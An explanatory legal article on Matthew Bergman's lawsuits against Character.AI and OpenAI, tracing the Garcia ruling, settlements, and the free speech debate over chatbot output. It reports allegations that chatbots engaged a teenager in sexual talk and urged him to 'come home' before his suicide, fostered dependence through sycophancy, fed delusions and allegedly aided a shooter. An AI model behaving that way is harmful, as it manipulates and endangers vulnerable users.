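# Free speech and technology law objections to Matthew Bergman's chatbot lawsuits

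## What are Bergman's chatbot suits, and what have the courts decided?

Matthew Bergman is an American product liability lawyer who built his practice on asbestos cases. In 2021 he founded the Social Media Victims Law Center, a Seattle firm that represents families who blame social media for harm to their children. Since October 2024 the firm has brought the same kind of case against chatbot companies. It first sued Character Technologies, whose app Character.AI lets users talk with invented or imitated personalities, and later sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Both products run on a large language model (LLM), a system that a developer trains on text to produce likely next words and then adjusts to behave in chosen ways. Bergman's clients say a chatbot harmed them or contributed to a relative's death. His critics, mostly free speech groups and law professors, object that the suits would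 make companies liable for words.

### The legal theory

Bergman treats the chatbot as a defective product. Under product liability law, a manufacturer must pay for injuries that its defective product causes, and under strict liability the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. Families may argue that the app's design made it unreasonably dangerous, for example because it lacked age checks or imitated human affection (a design defect), or that the company knew of a danger and did not disclose it (failure to warn).

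Bergman's complaints usually add negligence, which does require carelessness. The family must show that the company had a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against harming the user, called a duty of care, and failed to take them. If the user has died, relatives also sue for wrongful death to seek compensation for their own loss.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars government from abridging speech. It applies to a dispute between a family and a company because a court is part of the government. When a judge orders one private party to pay another over something it said, the state is penalizing speech. The Supreme Court reasoned this way in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), when it overturned a libel award to an Alabama city commissioner, and it has since applied the reasoning to other injury suits. A chatbot company therefore has a strong incentive to show that a family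 is suing over output, the words the chatbot produces in reply to a user, while Bergman has an equally strong incentive to keep the case focused on the app's design.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia filed the first of the suits, and the only one to produce a substantial ruling, on 22 October 2024, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. She sued in federal court in Orlando, Florida, over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. Bergman's firm represented her together with Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy organisation that is his co-counsel in many of the chatbot cases. The facts that follow are her allegations, as Judge Anne Conway set them out in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025).

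Setzer started using Character.AI in April 2023, at fourteen. He talked mainly with characters modelled on the television series *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Over the following months he withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and attributed them to social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and exchanged a few last messages with one of the characters, including a reply asking him to "come home". He died by suicide moments afterwards.

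Garcia sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The founders had worked on chatbots at Google before leaving to start the company. Google later supplied the company with computing power and, in August 2024, rehired both men as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal.

The defendants filed motions to dismiss, which are requests to end a case at the outset because the law would offer no remedy even if everything in the complaint were true. Their two main arguments were that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims and that Character.AI is a service and therefore falls outside product liability law. Conway signed an order on 20 May 2025 that let most of the case go forward.

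Conway first sided with Character Technologies, holding that it could assert its users' First Amendment rights. A chatbot is not a person and has no constitutional rights, but its users have a right to receive information because the First Amendment protects readers and listeners as well as speakers. A party can normally invoke only its own rights, but courts relax that rule for sellers. Conway relied on two older Supreme Court cases and found the company to be in a similar position. In one, a beer vendor asserted the rights of young men to whom Oklahoma would not let her sell. In the other, a lecturer asserted the right of unmarried people to obtain contraceptives.

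That let the company raise its users' rights, but those rights matter only if the output is speech. The defendants compared Character.AI's characters to the computer-controlled characters in video games and to people on social media, both of which courts have protected. Conway replied that they "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She cited a separate opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about how social media companies moderate posts. Barrett wrote that an algorithm which removes posts on its owner's instructions carries out a human choice, but she doubted whether the same holds when the owner leaves the judgment to an LLM. Conway thought Character.AI seemed closer to the LLM case, and she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

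Both sides have since read more into this sentence than it contains. Bergman's co-counsel, Tech Justice Law, says on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, that the judge concluded chatbot output lacks the human intent that speech requires. In fact, Conway declined to decide the question. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, complains of "only a cursory analysis" in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. FIRE is right that she let the case proceed without answering the question, but "cursory" is a little unfair, since she spent several pages on it and put much of the blame on the defendants' briefing.

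Conway split the complaint in two on the product question. Florida's strict liability rule developed around tangible things such as cars and water heaters, and courts generally refuse to treat ideas or words as products, but they disagree about apps. Conway drew on a Florida trial court's ruling that the ride-hailing app Lyft was a product, in a suit by a man who said the app had distracted the driver who hit him. His complaint concerned a fault in the app, not any idea in it.

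Garcia objected to content, specifically sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. She also objected to the app's design because it did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or screen out indecent material, and had characters that stammered and hesitated like people. Conway held that Character.AI is a product insofar as the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She acknowledged that the conversations may ultimately have caused the harm, but reasoned that they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Much of the later criticism is directed at this reasoning.

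Conway also ruled for Garcia on negligence, though on narrower grounds than Garcia's lawyers had offered. They argued that the company's control over the app created a special responsibility towards Setzer. Conway found no authority for that, but she accepted that a company that releases something with a foreseeable risk it can control owes a duty to reduce that risk. The failure-to-warn claim survived because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app had she known of its dangers. The claims against Google also survived, on the theory that it had supplied a component of the product and had knowingly assisted. Conway dismissed one claim for good, intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because Garcia had not been present when the conduct took place.

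None of this established that Garcia's story was true. On a motion to dismiss, the judge must accept the complaint's factual allegations, draw every reasonable inference in the plaintiff's favour, and decide whether those facts, if proved, could plausibly support a verdict. The judge does not yet weigh the other side's evidence. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that Conway inferred Google's knowledge of the danger partly from warnings its employees had raised before the founders left, and could not consider anything Google might have done about them afterwards. Whether the app was defective and whether a defect caused the death were questions for discovery (the exchange of evidence) and trial. The defendants could also still raise the speech defence at a later stage. A district court's order does not bind any other court.

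### Appeal, settlement and bankruptcy

A defendant who loses a motion to dismiss usually has to wait until the end of the case to appeal. A federal judge can make an exception for a legal question that controls the case, is open to real dispute and could end the litigation sooner. Character Technologies and Google asked Conway to make that exception.

Outside groups asked to file amicus briefs, which people who are not parties to a case file to inform or persuade the court. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), FIRE argued that early decisions about a new medium tend to shape the law that follows. It also argued that delay would prolong a chilling effect, in which people hold back lawful speech because they fear being sued or punished. Conway denied four requests to file briefs and called such briefs unhelpful on the point before her, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Won’t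 Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025).

On 15 July 2025 she also refused to allow an immediate appeal. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she thought the case would continue even if the appeals court reversed her, and that the appeals court could not review her holding without examining the factual allegations. Her second reason is hard to reconcile with the critics' position that the status of chatbot output is a pure question of law.

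The question never reached the appeals court. On 7 January 2026 Garcia and all the defendants told Conway they had reached a settlement in principle. Conway dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). According to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, the defendants also settled four similar suits. AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) places the settled cases in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas.

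Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, compiled from federal dockets, reports that Garcia dismissed her suit with prejudice on 15 October 2026, so she cannot bring it again, and that a Texas case ended the same way on 21 October. Established news outlets do not seem to have covered these dismissals, so this account relies for now on Moen's reading of the dockets. He also reports that the terms of the Garcia settlement are not on the docket.

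The bankruptcy is more certain, since the company announced it. The company said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), dated 12 October, that it had entered Chapter 11, the US procedure under which a company keeps operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. It hoped to complete a sale by early December and said it would wind the platform down if no suitable buyer appeared.

It is unclear how far the lawsuits contributed to Character Technologies' bankruptcy. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes the chief executive on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company blamed high development costs, and puts its debts at more than $50 million. The bankruptcy is therefore at best mixed evidence that liability destroys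 chatbot companies.

### The suits against OpenAI

Garcia is over, and the open questions are now before courts in California. Bergman's firm and Tech Justice Law filed seven suits there on 6 November 2025 against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Lanier Law Firm joined them as co-counsel in one of the suits, Shamblin.

| Case | Person harmed | Harm alleged | County |
|---|---|---|---|
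| Shamblin | Zane Shamblin | Death by suicide | Los Angeles |
| Fox | Joe Ceccanti | Death by suicide | Los Angeles |
| Lacey | Amaurie Lacey | Death by suicide | San Francisco |
| Enneking | Joshua Enneking | Death by suicide | San Francisco |
| Madden | Hannah Madden | Delusions and suicidal thoughts | Los Angeles |
| Brooks | Allan Brooks | Delusions | Los Angeles |
| Irwin | Jacob Irwin | Delusions and suicidal thoughts | San Francisco |

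The suits adapt the theory from Garcia to a general-purpose assistant. The lawyers say OpenAI fostered psychological dependence through human-sounding mannerisms, constant availability, a memory that stored intimate details, and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with and flattering the user. Lacey, who was seventeen, was the only minor among the seven. The missing age check, one of the plainest design faults in Conway's account of Character.AI, therefore helps little in the other six cases, which depend more on how ChatGPT converses.

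Later that month the firms asked for coordination, a California procedure that puts related cases from different counties before one judge without requiring them to be tried together. OpenAI supported the request, and Judge Stephen Murphy granted it in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February. He grouped twelve cases as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, recommended San Francisco as the site, and halted further challenges to the complaints until a coordination judge took over.

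One of the twelve is *Raine v. OpenAI*, probably the best-known ChatGPT case, which the parents of sixteen-year-old Adam Raine filed in August 2025. Edelson PC represents the Raines, not Bergman. Tech Justice Law helped prepare their original complaint but has since left the case. The Raines opposed coordination, so rulings in the shared proceeding will affect families who chose other lawyers and did not want to be part of it.

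National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) noted in May that the proceeding is titled "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", while OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings. The San Francisco court had not yet ruled on the speech or product questions at that time. It appears not to have ruled on either by early December 2026, though state trial court orders are easy to miss.

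On 14 October 2026, Tech Justice Law and co-counsel filed four more suits in San Francisco and expected them to join the proceeding, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same day, and Florida had done so in June. These state suits are separate from Bergman's, and the eight filed in October mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety.

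### The critics

The people and groups below mostly attack the legal theory and Conway's order. Few say much about Bergman himself, and some wrote about liability for AI output before he had sued any chatbot company.

- Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, wrote *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) with Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson.
- Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, took up the duty of care in *Negligent AI Speech* (2023).
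- Clay Calvert, a media law scholar at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), followed Garcia from its early months. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* examines the motion to dismiss that Character Technologies filed in January 2025.
- FIRE submitted its proposed amicus brief on 23 June 2025, after Conway's order.
- The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), two digital rights organisations, also asked for an immediate appeal, in CDT and EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), dated the same day.
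- Two technology industry associations, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), backed Google's request for an appeal on 25 June.
- TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank in Washington, takes the critics' side on free speech grounds.

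## Is what a chatbot says protected speech?

Conway said Character Technologies never explained why words from an LLM are speech. The critics have since offered two explanations. The first is that chatbot output carries the expression of the people who build and use the system. The second is that readers have a right to receive the output even if it carries no one's expression. Bergman's side rejects both arguments.

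### Human choices behind the output

FIRE (2025) argued in its June brief that an LLM comes from "deliberate programming" and from training by people who want certain kinds of answer. According to CDT and EFF, a developer first chooses the text the model learns from. People then grade draft answers against a standard the company sets, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like those they rated highly, a step known as reinforcement learning.

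In a later post about the brief, EFF gave the example of climate change. A company could tell its graders to reward answers that accept the scientific consensus and mark down answers that deny it, or the reverse. Either way, the chatbot's answers would tend to favor a position that people had picked. Developers can also write a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's messages. CDT and EFF point to the social media company X, whose chatbot brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions because, they say, programmers had told it to.

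Users also shape the output. Someone who asks a chatbot for a polite email to a noisy neighbour is plainly using it to say something of their own. CDT and EFF go further and include people who steer a chatbot without realising it. Their example is a journalist who was astonished when Microsoft's chatbot produced a confession of secret desires. They treat the confession as his expression because his prompts had invited it. This is a stretch, and it would also make Setzer a co-author of the messages that his mother blames for his death.

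In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), Bergman called chatbot technology "purely a process of statistical correlation" and said that, once a developer has set some rough parameters, the chatbot is "on its own". He contrasted this with a programmer who uses an algorithm to pursue a specific speech objective.

Garcia's lawyers had already made a version of this argument to Conway. Volokh and Bambauer (2025) read the passage aloud on their podcast. In it, the lawyers call LLMs "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that generate language without understanding it. They wrote that people who make films, songs and video games choose particular words and plots to communicate something, and that nobody does this for a chatbot's replies. They took the requirement of intent to communicate from *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), in which the Supreme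 Court protected flag burning, according to Bomboy's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* (2025).

Character Technologies replied that the intention test applies to conduct. A court has to ask whether someone who burns a flag means to send a message, because people also burn things for other reasons, but it does not ask a poet to prove what a poem means. Conway agreed about where the test came from, but she still wanted a reason to regard the output as expressive. The company is right about the test, but courts developed the easier rule for words when words always had an author.

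Three youth groups, Encode, Design It For Us and Young People's Alliance, supported Garcia in a joint amicus brief that a University of Colorado law clinic wrote. Grigic explains in *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case* that the clinic compared free speech with copyright, which does not protect work that no human created. The comparison is weak because copyright exists to reward authors, while the First Amendment also protects the public's access to what they wrote. For example, the government may not ban Shakespeare's plays even though they have no copyright.

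The groups had a stronger case when they asked for evidence. Encode's *Youth Advocacy Organizations File Brief in Case of First Impression Supporting Mother* (2025) urged Conway to find out how the technology works, who controls it and how people perceive it before she ruled. The critics' own examples support that request, because a system prompt that pushes a political claim involves far more human choice than an endearment that a character happens to produce for a teenager.

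Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at TechFreedom, argues in *AI + 1A* (2026) that as long as a person made some choice anywhere along the chain, judges should ask only whether the end product is expressive, not how much choice went into it. He points out that Jackson Pollock's paintings are protected even though Pollock did not know where every drop of paint would land. Barthold also relies on *Hurley* (1995), in which the Supreme Court let the organisers of a Boston parade exclude a gay group even though they had never edited the other marchers' messages into a single one.

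But Pollock meant to make his painting, and the parade organisers were defending a choice they had made. If any human choice, however remote, were enough for protection, nearly all software would be protected too. Barthold avoids that result by distinguishing a chatbot, whose whole purpose is to talk, from a coffee maker with a clock on it. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on what the output does for a reader and hardly at all on what the developer chose.

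### Can a company control a chatbot without speaking through it?

Garcia's complaint alleged that the defendants "design, program, train, operate, and control" all the characters on Character.AI. FIRE quoted that line against her, along with one blaming the defendants' "words, what they said to Sewell" through the product. But in March 2025 her lawyers told Conway that humans cannot examine many of the mathematical functions behind the output, "let alone control them", according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025). Bergman's phrase "on its own" also suggests that humans do not control the output.

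Bergman cannot simply drop the claim that the company controls its characters. Conway found a duty of care because the company had created a foreseeable risk that it was in a position to control, and that duty is in doubt if nobody controls the characters.

The two positions can be reconciled if "control" means control over how a chatbot tends to behave. A developer can train characters to flirt, to insist that they are human or to keep a conversation going, without composing or even imagining each sentence they produce. The developer can also foresee that some of this will reach a fourteen-year-old. A company can be negligent if it could have foreseen and reduced a dangerous tendency, even if nobody meant to tell Setzer to "come home".

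So the theory is coherent, but it requires Bergman to drop the allegation about what the defendants "said to Sewell," or at least to treat it as a figure of speech. The lawyers' statement that humans cannot control the functions must also refer only to the model's internal arithmetic, not to the behavior that training produces.

Even then, the reconciliation works better for a chatbot's manner, such as a stammer or a habit of flattery, which a developer can want without intending to say anything. EFF's climate example is harder to reconcile, because a company that rewards one side of a public argument does intend a message, even if it never sees the individual answers. A court that accepted Bergman's account of Character.AI would still need a separate answer for that company.

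The critics face a milder version of the same problem. FIRE says that training teaches a model to construct "the outputs that the developer intends". The more of the output a company intended, the harder it is to call a harmful reply an accident. Character Technologies did not take that risk. FIRE acknowledges that the defendants raised only their users' rights, not their own, which let them seek protection for the messages to Setzer without adopting them. So FIRE faulted Conway partly for overlooking an argument that the company had not made.

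### The right to receive information

Volokh begins his defence of chatbot output with the interests of readers. He asks listeners to imagine a robot that scans every book in a library and puts the text online, and a heartbroken reader who kills himself after reading one of them, *Romeo and Juliet*. Volokh and Bambauer agree that the First Amendment would protect the output, and Volokh thinks it would plainly defeat a suit against the company that runs the robot. Shakespeare is dead, the publisher may no longer exist and the company may not know the play is there, but the suit would still fail because other readers would lose access to the play if companies had to pay when a few people came to harm.

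The legal basis is a line of Supreme Court cases. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Post Office held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont wanted his *Peking Review* without returning the card, and the Court sided with him. CDT and EFF stress Justice William Brennan's separate opinion. He thought it unnecessary to decide whether a foreign government had any right to send propaganda, because Americans had a right to receive it.

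Barthold adds seven cases, including one on leaflets delivered door to door, one on books removed from a school library and one on a sex offender's access to social media. He acknowledges that one of them, *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), on films a man kept at home, was partly about privacy, and that only four justices joined the main opinion in the school library case. He also admits that the Court has sometimes described the right to hear as the counterpart of someone else's right to speak.

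Garcia's lawyers built their reply on that last point. Law360 reports that they argued that listeners' rights derive from a human speaker, and that none of the defendants claimed the words as their own. They also cited *Miles v. City Council of Augusta*, a 1980s case about Blackie the Talking Cat, whose owners objected to paying for a business licence. The appeals court said in a footnote that Blackie was not a person and had no right to free speech. According to Bomboy, the company answered that the footnote was a joke and did not consider listeners. That answer is fair, because the cat case shows that a chatbot has no rights of its own, and nobody in Garcia claimed otherwise.

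The argument about derivation is more serious. Chinese officials wrote the propaganda in *Lamont*, and Shakespeare meant something by *Romeo and Juliet*. Volokh's robot example involves no living person with a right to assert, but it still involves a human author. The Supreme Court has not yet decided a case about text that no human composed.

Still, the reasons the Court has given for the right seem to apply to chatbot output too. The right protects readers so that they can weigh ideas for themselves, and a patient benefits from an accurate explanation of her illness in the same way whether a doctor or an LLM wrote it. This is the better of the critics' two arguments because it does not require anyone to work out how much of a sentence came from the developer.

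Barthold relies on *Smith v. California* (1959), which may help the defendants less than he supposes. The Court threw out a bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book because the law did not require that he knew what was in it. It reasoned that a bookseller who is liable for the contents of every book will stock only those he has read, leaving the public with less to read. That is a strong argument against strict liability for a chatbot's output, but a weaker one against a claim that a company knew what its chatbot was doing to teenagers and carried on.

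### Justice Barrett's question

Conway took her doubts about LLMs from *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies remove and rank posts. A majority of the Supreme Court said that compiling a feed is expressive, like editing a newspaper. Barrett agreed, but asked whether a person has made an expressive choice when a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and an LLM decides which ones those are. She was also unsure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like.

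Conway found this "instructive" and gave the comparison with Character.AI one short paragraph.

FIRE correctly objects that Barrett spoke only for herself, about facts that were not before the Court, and said only that the answer "might" be different. But Conway had no binding authority to follow, and a trial judge in that position may reasonably look to a justice who has thought about the problem. A federal appeals court and a North Carolina court have also relied on the concurrence, as Barthold complains. FIRE also claims that there is no constitutionally significant difference between writing an algorithm to delete certain posts and training an LLM to judge them, but that assumes the answer to Barrett's question.

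Bambauer argues in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* that giving people what they want can be expression. Disney may design every detail of a superhero film to please paying audiences, and the film is still speech. She thinks the argument is even stronger for a chatbot, which answers questions that the user has actually asked. This resolves Barrett's worry about algorithms that cater to taste, but not quite Barrett's worry about delegation, since people at Disney approve the script. Bambauer also points out that Conway's order refers to "expressions within the app", but this is weak evidence because Conway was borrowing the phrase from the Lyft ruling.

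AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) makes the most telling criticism. Barrett was asking when a company that sorts other people's posts is exercising its own editorial judgment. In Garcia, the company relied on its users' right to receive new text, and Conway had just ruled that it could. It is odd to ask whether a human editor made a choice when the company is asserting a reader's right. Conway would have needed to explain why that right depends on a human author, and she did not, although Garcia's lawyers had given her an argument that it does.

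### Defamation and political control

The critics also say that Bergman's position would rule out defamation claims over chatbot output, a result few people would accept. Defamation requires a false statement of fact, and FIRE argues that if output is not speech, it states nothing. People have begun to bring such claims against AI companies. FIRE cites *Walters v. OpenAI*, which OpenAI won in a Georgia court in May 2025, and a suit against Meta by the activist Robby Starbuck.

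FIRE's argument proves less than FIRE thinks. Defamation law is older than the First Amendment and exists in countries without one, so a court could hold a company responsible for a damaging falsehood without deciding that the US Constitution covers the chatbot's output. The argument does count against Bergman's claim that output is "purely" statistical correlation, because if he is right, it is hard to say what false statement anyone has made about Starbuck.

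FIRE cites *Kohls v. Bonta* as further evidence that courts already treat AI output as speech. In that case, a federal judge blocked a California law against deceptive AI-made election material. But the plaintiff had used AI to make a political parody and published it himself. Bergman can accept that ruling because a person meant the parody to say something.

The warning about government control is more serious. Becca Branum of CDT told Bloomberg Government that, if chatbot output were not protected speech, a government could require chatbots to recognise only two genders, or only marriages between people of the same race. CDT and EFF imagine a law that makes chatbots "teach the controversy" about evolution. FIRE asks whether officials could make every AI system leave out the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black pilots of the Second World War, when a student asks about the integration of the armed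 forces.

FIRE also mentions activists who use AI to write advocacy material and candidates who use it to write campaign literature. These examples are less worrying because they publish the text as their own, so the First Amendment would protect them even on Bergman's theory. The student, however, only reads the chatbot's answer. If no human speaks through the chatbot and her right to read depends on a human speaker, she has no obvious free speech objection when the government edits that answer.

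Bergman rejected Branum's warning because, he said, chatbot output is not meant to communicate anyone's thoughts. That does not answer her, since this premise is what would let the government suppress viewpoints in the output. He could argue instead that the Constitution forbids officials to suppress a viewpoint even where they may regulate the medium. The Supreme Court took a similar position in *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992), when it held that a city could not single out certain messages within a category of speech that it was free to ban. But to use that case, he would have to concede that chatbot output is some kind of speech.

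### Speech that the First Amendment may not protect

Bergman could concede that chatbot output is speech and still win. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, told Bloomberg Government that something can be speech and also be "incitement or threats or sexual exploitation", and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. Garcia's lawyers argued as a fallback that speech loses protection when it furthers harmful conduct. If the speech was still protected, they argued, Conway should apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires a restriction to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

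Several critics leave open the possibility of liability. CDT and EFF took no position on who should win, and said protecting chatbot output as speech would not rule out liability. Volokh thinks the law might treat a conversation with one person differently from a book or a song, though he doubts this distinction helps a case against a chatbot. Barthold accepts that a plaintiff might overcome a First Amendment defense by showing that an LLM actively facilitated a suicide, but he wants the standard to be high.

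The traditional exceptions to free speech protection are hard to apply to chatbots because incitement and threats both depend on the speaker's state of mind. Incitement must be directed at producing imminent lawless action, and a threat is punishable only if the speaker was at least reckless about how it would come across. Bergman says there is no mind behind a chatbot's output, so he would have to rely on what the company knew and disregarded about the chatbot's behaviour. It is unclear whether courts would accept that instead.

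Bergman's most forceful argument is that it is "repugnant", as he told Bloomberg Government, to suppose that a minor has a constitutional right to "sexual grooming by a mechanistic predator". The main obstacle is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court held that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and that players' influence over the story made no difference, since children had long read books that let them choose the ending. AEI thinks this reasoning plainly covers chatbots. FIRE compares Setzer's conversations to interactive fan fiction, or to a chat with an actor dressed as a *Game of Thrones* character.

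*Brown* also held that children have First Amendment rights and that a state may not create a new category of speech to keep from them. If Bergman means that minors have no right to hear disturbing things from a chatbot, the case is squarely against him. But *Brown* was about violence, and it left in place an older rule from *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968) that states may ban the sale to minors of sexual material that is obscene for them, even if adults may buy it. In June 2025 the Court relied on that rule to uphold a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check visitors' ages.

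Bergman's argument is therefore fairly strong if he confines it to sexual material that a company's chatbot sends to a child. No court decided whether the messages to Setzer met the legal definition. The argument does not cover a character's remarks about suicide, and it does not help the six adults in his firm's first group of suits against OpenAI.

### Where the question is now

Garcia has settled and the California judges have yet to rule, but the speech defence is now at issue in a case that is not Bergman's. In April 2025 a gunman attacked Florida State University in Tallahassee. The widow of a man he killed has sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida, saying that ChatGPT helped him plan the shooting. OpenAI asked the court to throw out the suit. It says it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable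 For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she told the court the company cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct. A survivor, Reese Gourley, has sued separately, according to Cross (2026), in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*.

The facts make an argument based on the right to receive information less sympathetic. Setzer was both the reader and the person who died. In the Florida State case, the reader was the gunman, and the man he killed had no part in the conversation. An appeal would go to the Eleventh Circuit, where Character Technologies tried and failed to bring an appeal in Garcia.

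Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Unlike a family's suit for money after a death, this request would have the court control what a company may build and who may use it, which is much closer to the government power that Branum and FIRE warned about.

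## Does suing over design avoid the speech problem, and what would liability do to open-ended chatbots?

Bergman's main answer to the critics is that he sues over how a company builds its product, so no court has to punish an idea. He developed this approach against social media companies, which had long defeated lawsuits with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. He told Hepburn in *California Jury Finds Meta and Google Liable in Social Media Addiction Case*, a spring 2026 podcast episode, that his firm sued over features "unrelated to content", such as endless scrolling, likes, location sharing and the algorithms that choose what a user sees next. If a company designs an algorithm to be addictive, he said, "it doesn't matter what content is selected".

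He also told Hepburn that using words does not make anyone immune from a lawsuit. For example, employees can sue an employer whose racist tirades create a hostile workplace, even though the tirades are speech.

### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury gave the approach its first win at trial. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., said she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this worsened her mental health. Bergman's firm represented her, according to Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026). Mark Lanier, whose firm is co-counsel in the Shamblin suit against OpenAI, led her case at trial.

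The jury found both Meta and Google negligent. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, as Huamani (2026) reports in *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn’t a social media platform*. Meta's share of the initial $3 million was 70 percent, according to KFI AM 640's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case* (2026).

On 9 June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to order a new trial. She held that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred claims about addictive design, according to Daily Journal's *Judge upholds $6M social media addiction verdict against Meta, YouTube* (2026). She said the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content, Sunil (2026) reports in *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*. Meta and Google filed notices of appeal in July. Bansal (2026) reports in *Social Media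 Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* that Meta's appeal was still pending in early November and that the test cases scheduled after K.G.M.'s had ended without a verdict, mostly through settlements.

Bergman presents the verdict as a precedent for the chatbot cases, but a jury's verdict binds no other court, though Kuhl's reasoning may persuade other judges. The bigger difficulty is that design and content are harder to separate in a chatbot, because the training that makes it engaging also produces its sentences. On Instagram, other people made the posts and Meta built the scrolling. With a chatbot, as Bergman told Hepburn, "there is no third party involved". That weakens any defence under Section 230, but it also removes the division between the company's design and somebody else's words.

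### A mushroom guide and a speed filter

*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) is usually cited for the idea that words are not products. Two people foraged with *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate what they picked and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that strict product liability covers the physical book but not the ideas in it. It also refused to make publishers check their authors' facts.

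However, the Ninth Circuit accepted other judges' treatment of aeronautical charts as products, because a pilot uses a chart as a tool, much like a compass. It suggested that software that fails to do what its maker designed it to do might also count as a product.

Thirty years later the same court decided *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at more than 100 miles an hour. One of them had opened Snapchat's speed filter, which printed the user's speed on a photo or video. Their parents said Snap knew users were driving dangerously to record high speeds. The court let the parents sue, reasoning that Snap could have built a safer app without altering anything its users posted.

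Bergman's theory follows *Lemmon*, but he needs more than that case decided. The court ruled only on Section 230, not on whether the First Amendment protected Snapchat's speed filter or whether Snapchat was a product for strict liability. The facts also suited a design claim unusually well, because the danger came from driving fast and didn't depend on a message influencing anyone. Conway's order in *Garcia* allowed product claims about the app but not about the ideas in it, applying the distinction between design and content to a product that consists almost entirely of messages.

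### Age checks and reporting tools

The distinction works best for features that are separate from the conversation. A company can check ages, let users report a character or offer a filter for sexual material without changing what an adult may talk about. Bambauer rejects Conway's treatment of speech but says Conway's product ruling "seems correct" for age checks and for controls over indecent content. A federal judge in northern California had already allowed similar claims against social media companies for failing to provide parental controls and tools that let users limit their own use, as *Warning! The First Amendment Gives us a Right to Cause Addiction* (2024) recounts.

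Daniel Lyons, a law professor who writes for AEI, does not think the design label should matter even here. In *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (2026), he writes that the harm in Garcia "flows entirely from what the chatbot said". He compares the case to *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), in which the Supreme Court threw out damages against a church whose members had picketed a soldier's funeral with abusive signs. The father had sued for emotional distress without mentioning any particular message, but the signs had caused his distress. Lyons concludes that strict scrutiny should apply to Garcia. The state would then need a compelling interest and the least restrictive means of serving it, and few restrictions pass that test.

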